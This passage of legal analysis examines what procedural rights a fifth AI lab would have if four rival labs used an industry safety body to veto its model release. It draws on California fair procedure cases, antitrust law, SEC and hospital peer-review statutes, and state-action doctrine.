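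The university had told him the allegations, let him and his lawyer review the evidence, and offered him his own hearing and an appeal. He could also have submitted questions for officials to ask his former girlfriend. The California Supreme Court held that this was enough, and said private organizations should have the main responsibility for designing their own procedures. It repeated an earlier statement that a written reply may sometimes be enough. But a university that questions witnesses without the student present must find a meaningful way to tell him what they said, such as a transcript, a recording or a reasonably detailed summary.

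The four labs could therefore act quickly. On Thursday they could send the fifth lab the name of the test, its model's score and the score it needed, then take a written answer on Saturday and vote on Sunday, before the Monday release. Two days might be too short if the lab needed a week to repeat the test. But the four labs in the example did not name the test and voted before the fifth could reply, which would violate even this informal version of the duty.

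### A large company and one product

The California cases are mostly about careers. In *Ezekial v. Winkley* (1977), for example, the state supreme court protected a surgical resident whose dismissal from a hospital would in practice have kept him from becoming a surgeon. A footnote in *Potvin* limits its holding to insurers that remove individual physicians from their lists. A lab has no career to lose, and it could keep selling its older models while the body held back the new one.

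At least one company has won on this ground. Palm Medical Group, a clinic in Fresno, treated work injuries. The State Compensation Insurance Fund, which insured employers against the cost of those injuries, refused to admit the clinic to its network. A jury found the exclusion unfair and awarded the clinic $1,131,000, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In *Palm Medical Group, Inc. v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2008), the California Court of Appeal held that the Fund had enough power over the local market to owe applicants fair procedure. The court reinstated the judgment, Courthouse News reported.

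The Court of Appeal based the duty on the Fund's market power, and a private body may have just as much. This weakens an objection the four labs could raise, that the Fund was a public enterprise and their body is not. The reasons for the duty also apply to companies. The judges in *Falcone* were concerned about patients' freedom to choose a doctor as well as Falcone's income, and an AI lab's customers have a similar interest in choosing a model.

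The fifth lab would find it harder to win if the dispute concerned only one product. Bob Yari was a producer of *Crash*, which won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2006. The Academy and the Producers Guild decided that he did not count as a producer for the award, and he appealed to both without success, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2008). In *Yari v. Producers Guild of America* (2008), the California Court of Appeal held that the right to fair procedure did not cover that decision. The four labs would say that they too had ruled on one product and had left the fifth lab free to make others. The fifth lab could answer that Yari lost only an honor, and that the Academy had not stopped anyone from seeing his film.

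The lab might not have to show that the body had expelled it. In *Salkin v. California Dental* (1986), a California appeals court rejected the idea that courts can never review professional discipline milder than expulsion. In *Ezekial*, the state supreme court had already described the rule as covering organizations that can control the terms of practicing a trade. A body that must approve every major release has that kind of control.

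A judge applying *Potvin* would ask how the veto would affect an ordinary, competent AI developer. A two-week delay might do little harm, but an indefinite stop on a lab's main model could do serious damage. The harm would be greater if the members also withdrew computing power the lab needed for its other work. A California court could reasonably require fair procedure in that case, but would be less likely to require it for a short delay.

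The fifth lab's bargaining power counts against it. Its lawyers could have negotiated a right to a hearing before it joined, whereas Potvin was one of 16,000 participants on MetLife's lists. That is a good reason not to rewrite the agreement for the lab's benefit, though a weaker one if the lab had to join to get computing power.

### Schools and racehorses

Federal courts impose a similar duty on organizations that accredit schools. Accreditation matters to a school partly because its students generally need it to get federal loans and grants. The plaintiffs in these cases are institutions, so a lab citing them would not have to explain why a company deserves protection. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, quoted a description of the duty as one that "quasi-public" professional organizations and accreditors owe their members, in a case about a college whose claim the trial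 judge had dismissed.

In *Prof'l Massage Training v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schs* (2015), a massage school sued after losing its accreditation. The trial judge heard new evidence over several days, awarded the school more than $400,000 and ordered the accreditor to reinstate it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, held that the judge should have asked only whether the accreditor had acted arbitrarily or unreasonably and whether substantial evidence supported its decision, rather than decide the matter afresh. It ordered judgment for the accreditor, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2015). The law firm RPB wrote in *Fourth Circuit Recognizes Limited Federal Common-Law Due Process Review of Accreditation Decisions* that the opinion left schools little room to get a closer review through state-law claims.

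A body of AI labs does not control access to federal money, so the analogy is weak. It would be stronger if federal agencies bought only models that the body had approved. Even then, the fifth lab would find it hard to overturn a decision that rested on a careful test report. A court would have much less reason to defer to the decision if the other four labs had voted without recording their reasons.

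English courts reached a similar position in a horse racing case. Florence Nagle trained racehorses, but the Jockey Club, which controlled flat racing in Britain, refused to license women, so her head lad had to hold the license instead. The club argued that she could not sue because it had no contract with her. In *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), the Court of Appeal let her case proceed, reasoning that a body with a monopoly over a trade may not arbitrarily keep someone out of it. The club then settled and gave her a license.

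*Bradley v Jockey Club* (2005) shows how limited that protection may be once a body has held a proper hearing. The club's tribunals had disqualified Graham Bradley, a former jockey, for five years because he had passed on inside information about horses for money. The High Court judge treated his role as supervisory, whether or not Bradley had a contract with the club: he would check that the tribunal had acted lawfully and that its penalty fell within a reasonable range, but would not choose the penalty himself. The Court of Appeal agreed, and Bradley lost. An English court would show the same deference to a body that blocked a lab's product. The lab would also have to argue that a principle about a person's right to work protects a company.

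### The body's own promises

A lab can bring a contract claim without relying on any of these analogies, because American courts commonly treat an association's rules as a contract with its members. Even a very large company can therefore sue when the association breaks those rules. In California, an association that owes fair procedure must also follow its own rules when it expels a member.

An industry body's bylaws can give members detailed procedural rights. The American Dental Association's bylaws, as the California Supreme Court described them in 1979, entitled a member facing discipline to written notice, a written decision with the facts behind it, and an appeal to a council. The council had to decide whether the evidence supported the decision and give its reasons in writing. A lab with similar rights would be far better off than one that depended on the common law.

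But courts often hesitate to enforce such rules. In that 1979 case, *California Dental Association v. American Dental Association*, the California Supreme Court held that even when an organization has plainly broken its bylaws, a judge must weigh the injured party's rights against the organization's independence and the burden on the courts. Judges are also reluctant to interpret an organization's technical rules for it. A judge needs no knowledge of AI to spot a missed notice deadline, but if the rules let the four labs block a model that posed "unacceptable risk", the judge would probably accept any reasonable reading of that phrase.

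A contract claim would be harder still if the agreement let the industry body act "in its sole discretion". California law implies a promise of good faith in every contract, but courts seldom use it to override an express right. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had paid for rights to Tom Waits's early recordings under a contract that let it refrain from marketing them "at its election". The company refused to license some of the songs because Waits objected, and the firm that had sold it the rights sued. The California Court of Appeal ruled for the record company. A lab that agreed to similar wording could expect to lose too, unless it could show that without a duty of good faith it would have received nothing in return for its own promises.

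A lab in California would usually have to finish the body's internal appeals before suing over unfair treatment. In *Westlake Community Hospital v. Superior Court* (1976), the state supreme court also required a doctor whose hospital had held a hearing to get the hospital's decision set aside before she sought damages. If a body's rules require a hearing, evidence and findings of fact, the court normally reviews the record of that hearing instead of holding a new trial. This gives some protection to a body that holds a serious hearing.

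### What does a lab give up by joining?

The other four labs would argue that the fifth cannot complain about the veto because it agreed to it. The muffler dealers in *Perma Life Mufflers, Inc. v. International Parts Corp* (1968) faced the same argument. They claimed that their franchise agreements with Midas violated antitrust law by restricting where they could buy parts and where they could sell. The lower courts ruled against them because they had willingly signed the agreements and profited from them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that private lawsuits deter antitrust violations and that the dealers had to accept the restrictions to get a franchise.

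Several justices wrote separately that a plaintiff who was about equally responsible for an illegal scheme should lose. The Court used a similar test in a securities case, *Bateman Eichler v. Berner* (1985), but added that barring the suit must not seriously interfere with enforcing the law. A lab that accepted the veto because it needed access to the members' computing power would be in a similar position to the Midas dealers, but one that had helped design the veto would have a much weaker case.

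If the body asks members to waive future antitrust claims when they sign, the waiver would probably fail. A company can release claims over past conduct, as firms do when they settle lawsuits. But in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court said it would not enforce an agreement that waived in advance the right to pursue antitrust remedies. Otherwise, firms could use contracts to excuse antitrust violations before committing them.

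The labs can, however, agree to have arbitrators rather than courts decide antitrust claims. In *Mitsubishi*, the Court sent a Puerto Rican car dealer's antitrust claim to arbitrators in Japan, and lower courts have since enforced arbitration clauses in purely domestic antitrust cases. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced a ban on group claims even though proving a single merchant's case would have cost more than the merchant could recover. Cost would be less of an obstacle for an AI lab, but the lab would give up a jury and almost any chance of appeal, because courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds.

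A lab might still prefer arbitration. Arbitrators can move faster than a court and hear evidence about a dangerous capability in private. If the rules sent each dispute to a neutral arbitrator before a stop took effect, the arbitration might itself satisfy the duty of fair procedure. Whether it would is less clear if the lab could go to an arbitrator only after the stop had begun. The four could argue that the lab had agreed to this as part of the body's process. The lab would reply that, under the second *Pinsker* decision, a later hearing before someone else does not make up for the hearing the body should have held. Customers did not sign the rules, so the arbitration clause would not ordinarily keep them out of court.

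The labs might also choose the law of a state with no strong fair-procedure doctrine. California courts usually respect such a choice, but they can refuse if the chosen law conflicts with a fundamental California policy and California has a materially greater interest in the dispute. The fifth lab would cite *Potvin*, where the California Supreme Court held that the right to fair procedure overrode a signed contract. The other four would answer that the court was protecting doctors from insurers, and that a bargain among five large companies is different.

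### A new hearing

A lab that wins on fair procedure should expect the court to order the body to decide again. Pinsker asked the court to make the societies admit him, but the justices found no precedent for that when the only fault was the lack of a hearing. Falcone won admission because the medical society's reason for rejecting him was invalid. Similarly, a court might lift a stop if the body's rule was irrational, but if the four had only failed to hear the fifth lab, it would normally just order them to hear it.

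Antitrust damages could be far larger, because the court would triple the lab's losses. The same losses might bring no damages under *Pinsker*. Palm Medical did win damages in a fair-procedure case, but the clinic had to prove its losses to a jury and received no multiple of them.

Pinsker sued in 1962 and won an order for a new hearing in 1974. MetLife removed Potvin in 1992, and eight years later he still had to prove that it owed him fair procedure. A lab with a model due out on Monday could not wait that long, so it would need a judge to suspend the stop quickly. When California courts review the record of a private body's hearing, they can suspend its decision while the case continues, unless that would be against the public interest. The four labs would then have to show the judge the safety evidence they had refused to show the fifth.

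## What procedure do statutes require of private disciplinary bodies?

Two federal statutes describe how a private body should treat someone it disciplines. The Securities Exchange Act, as amended in 1975, governs stock exchanges and similar bodies. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 applies to hospitals and medical societies that discipline doctors. Both show what Congress has demanded of private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits, though neither covers AI labs.

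### How an exchange disciplines a member

In 1975 Congress let the SEC review individual disciplinary decisions, a power it lacked when Silver sued. The SEC may now register an exchange only if the exchange's rules provide a fair procedure for disciplining members, rejecting applicants and limiting anyone's access to its services.

Under the U.S. Code, an exchange that wants to discipline a member must bring specific charges, notify the member of them, give it a chance to defend itself, and keep a record. If the exchange imposes a penalty, it must issue a statement that explains what the member did, which law or exchange rule this violated, and why the penalty is justified. If four labs had the same duty when blocking a fifth lab's model, they would have to name the safety test it failed, cite the rule that made failing it grounds for a stop, and explain why they were blocking the release.

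Outsiders have similar rights. An exchange that wants to limit someone's access to services offered by the exchange "or a member thereof" must tell that person the specific grounds and let him answer them. This would cover Silver's private wires, which the Exchange's members provided. A dealer in his position today would have a statutory right to the explanation that the Exchange refused to give him, without having to request it first as he did under *Silver*.

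The Act sets few rules for the hearing itself. Its section on exchange discipline sets no minimum time to prepare, does not specify who may sit on the panel, and gives no right to cross-examine witnesses. Each body fills these gaps with its own rules, which generally need the SEC's approval. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the defendant in the constitutional case *Alpine v. FINRA*, is a private body that oversees brokers and works under a nearly identical provision. It gives a firm 25 days to answer a complaint. A professional hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hear the case.

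*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, another part of the Act, gives the SEC power to review the result. The exchange must promptly report any final penalty to the SEC, and the member then has thirty days to ask for review. The SEC can also take up a case that nobody has appealed. It checks whether the member did what the exchange found, whether that broke the rules, and whether the rules and the way the exchange applied them are consistent with the purposes of the Act. If it cannot make those findings, it must set the penalty aside.

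Even when the member is guilty, the SEC may cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or that burdens competition more than the Act's purposes justify. If an exchange has cut off an outsider and the SEC finds that this places an unjustified burden on competition, the SEC must order the exchange to restore access. At the time of Silver, only an antitrust court could have ordered that.

A member that loses at the SEC has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the decision. The court accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

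An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty, but the SEC can suspend it, and the Act requires a fast procedure, in appropriate cases, for deciding whether to do so. This procedure would be the most valuable part of the scheme for a lab about to release a model, because a specialist agency could lift the block without waiting for a lawsuit.

An exchange can suspend a member before a hearing only if another self-regulatory body has already suspended or expelled the member, or if the member is in such financial or operating trouble that it cannot safely stay in business. An exchange may also immediately cut off an outsider who does not meet its requirements for access and could not keep that access without endangering investors or others. In each case it must promptly offer a hearing, and the SEC can lift the suspension in the meantime. This partly answers Justice Stewart's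 objection in *Silver* about the swindler, because an exchange could now disconnect him before a hearing if he failed its requirements for access.

### Antitrust immunity under SEC supervision

Courts have inferred exchanges' antitrust immunity from the SEC's supervision. The 1975 amendments did not expressly grant it.

Richard Gordon, a small investor, sued two exchanges and two brokerage firms in 1971 because exchange members charged fixed commissions on orders below $500,000. He sought $1.5 billion in treble damages. Members of the New York exchange had set minimum commissions since 1792, when its founders promised one another to charge at least a quarter of one percent. Such an agreement would ordinarily be illegal per se.

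In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the exchanges. Justice Harry Blackmun called it the "different case" that footnote 12 of *Silver* had left open. The 1934 Act specifically let the SEC change commission rates. The SEC had been studying them seriously since the late 1950s, had required major changes, and had abolished fixed rates from 1 May 1975. If courts also applied antitrust law to commissions, an exchange might be unable to obey both a court and the SEC. The two could easily disagree, because antitrust law protects only competition, while the SEC must also consider the economic health of investors and exchanges.

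Three justices warned against reading the decision too broadly. William O. Douglas, the former SEC chairman, wrote that the SEC had to be "actively and aggressively" using its power to review a practice, and that merely having the power was not enough. Potter Stewart, joined by William Brennan, added that firms do not escape antitrust law just because an agency has jurisdiction over them.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court was more generous in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), voting five to four to give immunity to restrictions on trading in mutual fund shares. The SEC had not closely supervised all of these restrictions, but it had accepted them for more than thirty years, and the majority treated that acceptance as an informed decision to leave them alone.

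The Court extended this immunity in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors alleged that, during the technology boom of the late 1990s, ten investment banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to buyers who promised to buy more later at rising prices, paid unusually high commissions on other trades, or took less attractive shares as well. The investors argued that an antitrust suit could not conflict with securities law because the SEC itself disapproved of these practices.

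Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six justices, accepted that the SEC disapproved of the conduct but still held that the suit was barred. He drew four factors from earlier cases: the conduct must lie at the heart of what securities law regulates, the SEC must have authority over it, the SEC must use that authority, and applying both securities and antitrust law must create a conflict serious enough to make them "clearly incompatible".

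Breyer found a conflict because the line between legal and illegal conduct was very fine. For example, a bank could ask an investor what price he might pay for more shares over the next three to six months, but it could not solicit orders for the days just after the sale. Juries around the country would draw that line inconsistently, and banks that feared treble damages would avoid useful conversations as well as illegal ones. Breyer also saw little need for antitrust suits because the SEC enforced its rules, investors could sue under the securities laws, and the SEC had to consider competition when it made rules.

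Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, pointing out that both main securities statutes preserve "any and all" other legal remedies, and that the Sherman Act was already more than forty years old when Congress passed them. The majority replied that the Court had necessarily rejected this argument in *Gordon*. Thomas's reading of the text is stronger, but no other justice joined his dissent.

None of these three cases concerned discipline, but their reasoning probably protects an exchange's disciplinary decisions too, because the SEC now reviews them one by one. Federal appeals courts have also protected exchanges through immunity. In *Barbara v. New York Stock Exchange* (1996), the Second Circuit held that an exchange is absolutely immune from damages when it performs disciplinary duties under the Act. A broker who thinks an exchange has treated him unfairly should therefore usually go to the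 SEC.

A body of AI labs could not claim implied antitrust immunity today because no agency supervises it. If Congress passed an AI safety law that only let an agency test models, a court would still have little reason to infer an exemption, because the agency would have no authority over the body's decisions. The agency would probably need the power to review each decision to block a product, and would need to use that power.

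If Congress created such a system, *Credit Suisse* could leave the fifth lab without an antitrust claim even if the other four had broken the agency's rules. The lab could reply that Breyer expressly left open whether banks would be immune if they divided up markets, and that blocking a rival's product is more like dividing up markets than selling new shares together. It could also appeal to the agency, which might help it more than an antitrust suit that took years.

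### When a hospital disciplines a doctor

Doctors need a hospital's permission, called clinical privileges, to treat patients there. In peer review, other doctors on the hospital's staff evaluate their work and can recommend restricting or ending those privileges. In the 1980s, doctors who had lost privileges were suing the colleagues who had judged them, and the surgeon in *Patrick v. Burget* won a large antitrust verdict.

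Congress responded in 1986, finding that the threat of treble damages "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in peer review. According to the House report, quoted in a court opinion in UNLV's *Medical Staff Boycotts*, reviewers often won these lawsuits, but this might not be enough. Ho (2014), in *HCQIA Does Not Provide Adequate Due Process Protection, Improve Healthcare Quality*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department opposed antitrust immunity. The Justice Department argued that antitrust law improved care by stopping doctors from excluding innovative or cheaper competitors.

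The compromise protects hospitals and reviewers from damages if they meet four conditions in the U.S. Code. They must reasonably believe they are furthering good health care. They must make a reasonable effort to find out the facts. They must give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or some other procedure that is fair in the circumstances. They must reasonably believe that the facts justify their action.

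The Act describes one procedure that automatically satisfies the third condition. The hospital first sends the doctor a notice that states the proposed action, the reasons for it, and his right to a hearing, and summarizes his rights at the hearing. He must have at least 30 days to request a hearing. If he does, the hospital sends a second notice with the time and place and a list of any witnesses it expects to call. The hearing must be at least 30 days after this second notice.

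At the hearing, the doctor may bring a lawyer, call witnesses, cross-examine opposing witnesses, and submit evidence that a court might not admit. He may also file a written statement at the end. The hospital must make a record of the hearing, and he can buy a copy. Afterward, he is entitled to the panel's written recommendation and the hospital's written decision, each with an explanation of its basis.

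The hospital can hold the hearing before an arbitrator whom the doctor also accepts, or before a hearing officer or panel that the hospital appoints. Nobody it appoints may be in "direct economic competition" with the doctor. If Congress applied that rule to AI, none of the four labs' executives could sit on the panel. But the rule covers only the hearing, so the competitors could still bring the complaint. The Act also leaves the final decision to the hospital, which normally does not compete with its own doctors the way four labs compete with a fifth.

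Congress also limited immunity to decisions about a doctor's competence or professional conduct. A hospital is not immune if it punishes a doctor mainly because of his fees, advertising or other ways of competing for patients. The federal government and state attorneys general can still sue, and the protection does not cover civil rights claims. A doctor can also still ask for an injunction (Benson, Benson and Stein, *Hospital Quality Improvement*, 2016). A similar law for AI would therefore let a restrained lab ask a judge to lift the stop, but would usually shield the industry body from treble damages.

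The usual procedure could leave a dangerous doctor at work for two months, so the Act makes two exceptions for urgent cases. A hospital may suspend or restrict a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates, without the usual notice or hearing. It may also suspend a doctor immediately if failing to do so "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual". It must afterwards give the doctor notice and a hearing or other adequate procedure, but the Act sets no deadline for this.

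The case of Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist in Dallas, shows how much leeway courts may give hospitals to impose urgent restrictions. His hospital restricted his privileges for just under 29 days while other doctors reviewed his cases, then suspended some of those privileges for about five months. The trial judge held that the hospital was immune for the suspension but let a jury consider the earlier restrictions. The jury awarded Poliner more than $360 million, which the judge cut to about $33 million including interest. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit threw out the award, holding that the hospital was immune for the restrictions too.

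### How often doctors overcome the presumption

A court must presume that the hospital met all four conditions unless the doctor proves that it probably failed at least one. The presumption matters most before trial, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence to send the case to a jury. The hospital usually wins at that stage unless the doctor shows that a reasonable jury could find the review inadequate.

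Doctors clearly seldom win, although published decisions cannot provide a reliable success rate because hospitals may settle the cases they expect to lose. In 2001 the Nevada Supreme Court observed that federal courts had interpreted the presumption almost exclusively in favor of immunity, but it refused immunity in the case before it, where a hospital had punished a doctor partly for reporting his concerns to outside agencies. In *Brown v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services* (1996), the Tenth Circuit upheld a verdict for a doctor because a jury could find that a review based on only two patients' charts was not a reasonable effort to get the facts.

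Proof of a bad motive is often not enough, because a reviewer who dislikes a colleague can still reasonably believe that the colleague is dangerous. In 2011 Maryland's highest court considered the case of a doctor who said her hospital had retaliated against her for reporting poor care. It held that evidence of retaliation matters only if it would let a jury find that the hospital failed one of the four conditions, or that its decision was not really about professional conduct.

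A hospital that departs from the detailed rules may still keep its immunity, because it can argue that it used another fair procedure. National Law Review's *Health Care Providers Are Immune to Civil Liability, Despite Peer-Review Shortcomings* describes a South Carolina doctor who complained of inadequate notice and an inadequate hearing. The federal judge had doubts about the procedure but ruled for the hospital without a trial in 2012.

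Immunity can also cover what a hospital does after its decision. In *Weiner v. St. Peter's* (2025), a doctor argued that he could at least sue over the hospital's announcements about him to staff, patients and the public. The court disagreed because it considered announcing a change in a doctor's status part of the review.

A doctor who sues without a reasonable basis may have to pay the hospital's legal fees. A restrained lab could afford those fees, but the presumption would be a serious obstacle because the lab would have to prove that the four had acted unreasonably, and much of the evidence would be in their files.

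### The two procedures compared

| | Exchange disciplining a member | Hospital disciplining a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Specific charges | Proposed action, reasons, and the right to a hearing |
| Time to prepare | No minimum in the section on exchange discipline | At least 30 days to request a hearing, then at least 30 days' notice of its date |
| Panel | No rule in that section | An agreed arbitrator, or an officer or panel not in direct economic competition with the doctor |
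| Witnesses | No rule in that section | List of the hospital's expected witnesses; right to call and cross-examine witnesses |
| Record | The exchange must keep one | The doctor may have one made and buy a copy |
| Reasons | Statement of the conduct, the rule broken, the penalty and the reasons for it | Written recommendation and written decision, each with its basis |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals | No agency appeal; the doctor can sue |
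| Immunity | None expressly granted; courts infer it from SEC supervision | From damages, if the hospital meets the four conditions, which courts presume |

Although the column for hospitals lists more rules, a hospital can ignore all of them and keep its immunity if its procedure was otherwise fair. The Act expressly provides that failing to follow the detailed rules is not in itself a failure to provide an adequate procedure. Ho argues that this provision has let courts overlook procedural protections that would otherwise meet constitutional standards. An exchange, by contrast, must follow its shorter list in every ordinary disciplinary case, and the SEC can censure it or revoke its registration if it does not.

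A blocked lab would probably do better under the exchange model. An agency could examine the safety evidence, ask whether the four had a commercial motive, and lift the stop if it found one. The hospital model would give the lab a more neutral panel, but the lab would have to sue if the body ignored the panel's advice. The four labs might prefer the hospital model because no regulator would check their decisions and a judge would presume they had acted properly.

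### Captured regulators and sham reviews

Critics of self-regulation in the securities industry say the dominant firms control it. The best example comes from the SEC's 1996 report on the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran the Nasdaq market. Dealers had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The SEC found that the association had been slow to investigate these dealers, who had great influence over it. The association had been much keener to discipline small firms whose fast trading cut into the dealers' profits.

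A regulator with the power to review discipline can still miss the cases that an industry body never brings. The SEC had supervised the association for decades when two finance professors drew attention to the odd-eighths pattern in 1994. Defenders can reply that the system corrected itself, since the association later agreed to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years and to put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases. The Exchange Act also requires every exchange to have at least one director who represents companies and investors and has no ties to a member or broker.

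In medicine, critics complain of "sham" reviews, in which a hospital uses peer review to get rid of a troublesome doctor. Ho's main example is Thomas Wieters, a surgeon in South Carolina who complained about medication errors and poor patient monitoring. His hospital called him disruptive and suspended him without a hearing, although a committee of surgeons had found no problem with the quality of his care. The courts upheld the hospital's immunity and ordered him to pay $357,000 toward its legal fees, and he went bankrupt. State inspectors later found serious threats to patient safety at the hospital.

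The suspension did lasting damage because the hospital reported it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals must check before they grant privileges. The same 1986 Act created the register and requires hospitals to report any restriction that lasts more than 30 days. A doctor can ask the government to correct a report, but Ho says fewer than 5 percent of these appeals succeed.

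Hospitals argue that without immunity, they would spend years in court with angry doctors and nobody would volunteer to review a colleague. Gruessner, a critic, replies that this assumes the doctors got a fair process, and cites a review of California hospitals that found inconsistent procedures and conflicts of interest. Poliner's lawyer, Karin Zaner, argued in American Medical News (2008) that punishing unethical reviewers need not frighten honest ones. Another lawyer warned the publication that committees that ignore their own procedures may lose the separate immunity that state laws provide.

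Benson and colleagues would abolish all the special state and federal protections because they think the system is both too lenient and too harsh. Most reviewers work at the same hospital as the doctor under review. In one survey, outside reviewers did less than 1 percent of the review work at 87 percent of hospitals. A hospital that persistently fails to report discipline can lose its immunity for three years, but as of 2016 the government had never imposed that penalty. Benson and colleagues also cite a 1999 study of state laws, which found that only a strong penalty for failing to report affected how many disciplinary actions hospitals reported.

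That study is the best evidence against the bargain Congress made in 1986, because it suggests that protecting reviewers does little to make them stricter. But it measured reports rather than the quality of reviews, and it does not show what would happen if reviewers lost all protection. Immunity may also do little to make a body of AI labs stricter. It would make the four labs less afraid to block the fifth lab's model, but each of them will soon want approval for its own model and so has a reason to be lenient with the others.

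## When does the Constitution bind a private body?

The guarantee of due process restrains only government, so a lab blocked by its competitors would first have to prove that the industry body's vote was state action.

A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits how much government power Congress can hand to private parties. It would matter only if Congress gave the body legal authority over releases.

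### A private pact

If the labs set up the body themselves, the restrained lab almost certainly has no constitutional claim, because a company does not become a government by controlling something that others need. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania utility had cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity for nonpayment, and she argued that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. The state closely regulated the utility, which had at least a partial monopoly, but the Supreme Court found no state action because the state had not ordered the disconnection. The same reasoning would protect cloud companies that withdrew a lab's computing power.

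In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), a private association had even more influence, because it pushed a public university into punishing its own employee. The NCAA, which governs college sports, found that the University of Nevada, Las Vegas had broken the association's rules 38 times and blamed the basketball coach, Jerry Tarkanian, for ten of the violations. It put the team on probation for two years and threatened further penalties unless the university removed him from its sports program during the probation. A university official who reviewed the case doubted the NCAA's evidence but thought the university had to obey or leave the association, and the university suspended Tarkanian.

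The suspension was state action because the university was public. Tarkanian argued that the NCAA was a state actor too, since it had forced the university to suspend him. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the NCAA's rules came from hundreds of colleges, most of them outside Nevada, and that the university had opposed the NCAA throughout the investigation. He added that even if the university could not realistically leave the NCAA, a private monopolist does not become a state actor by pressuring a public body. The dissenters thought that the NCAA and the university had acted jointly because the university had agreed in advance to accept the NCAA's findings.

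Stevens noted that an association of mostly public schools in a single state might be different. *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) concerned such an association. It had fined a private school $3,000 and kept its football and boys' basketball teams out of the playoffs for two years because the football coach had written to incoming students about spring practice. Public schools made up 84 percent of the association's members, and their officials ran it. Members of the state board of education sat on its governing bodies without a vote, and its staff could join the state pension system. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that the association was so entwined with the state that the Constitution bound it.

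Brentwood still lost in 2007, when the Court held that the school had received notice and a chance to respond, and that any unfairness in how the association's board heard evidence privately had made no difference. A lab that proved state action would likewise have won only the right to argue that the procedure was unfair.

A body of five private companies is very different from the Tennessee association. If a federal agency bought only models that the body had approved, the agency's purchasing decisions would be state action, but under *Tarkanian* the body's vote might not be. The restrained lab would probably have a serious argument under *Brentwood* only if government officials helped run the body, rather than just attending its meetings.

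### A pact urged by the White House

Government pressure can also turn a private decision into state action. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government must have coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat it as the government's own. Merely approving a private company's decision is not enough.

The September accord at the White House falls well short of that because it left each company responsible for its own technology. Even if a president asked the labs to create a peer veto, that request would probably not make every later vote state action if the labs wrote the rules and decided each case themselves. A lab whose model was blocked would have a much better claim if an official had told the other four which model to stop and threatened their federal contracts.

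Many cases would fall between those two. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), a California election office reported a lawyer's post about election fraud to Twitter, which labeled the post disputed and later suspended his account for other posts. The Ninth Circuit held that Twitter had not become a state actor, because it applied its own rules and was free to ignore the report. The four labs could make the same argument if an official told them he was worried about a model and they then voted to block it.

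If the government obviously coerced the industry body, the lab whose product was blocked may do better to sue the official responsible, because some courts are reluctant to hold a private company liable for doing what the government forced it to do. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. That was a free speech case, but it shows that officials cannot always avoid the Constitution by working through private firms.

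White House encouragement would not protect the labs from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved of the plan. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained it in the way Congress had specified. Labs that imposed a veto at the president's request could therefore face treble damages as well as a constitutional claim, which would make this the worst of the three arrangements for them.

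### A body with power from Congress

Congress could protect the labs from antitrust liability, but it could not simply let four of them decide what the fifth may sell. Under the law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal could set maximum working hours for the whole industry by agreeing on them with representatives of more than half the miners. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. Every producer owed a heavy tax, but those that accepted the scheme got most of it back. The Supreme Court held that the law denied due process because it gave power over a business to private people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

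A statute that gave legal force to a vote of any four of five labs would have much the same defect. Congress fixed the coal scheme by letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court explained how little an agency may need to do. Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private company forecasts the fund's finances, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the forecasts to set the payment rate. Challengers complained that the commission merely rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court answered that private recommendations must not take effect "without an agency's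 say-so, regardless of how freely given" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). An agency that nearly always accepted the labs' advice might therefore satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, as long as the advice took no effect until the agency agreed.

The forecasts in that case were mostly arithmetic, and the commission appointed the private company's board and approved its budget. A recommendation to keep a competitor's model off the market takes far more judgment, but the agency's power to reject the recommendation would matter more than how hard the question is.

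### The racehorse cases

Courts disagree about whether an agency can wait until a private body has acted before reviewing what it did. The dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which lets a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority.

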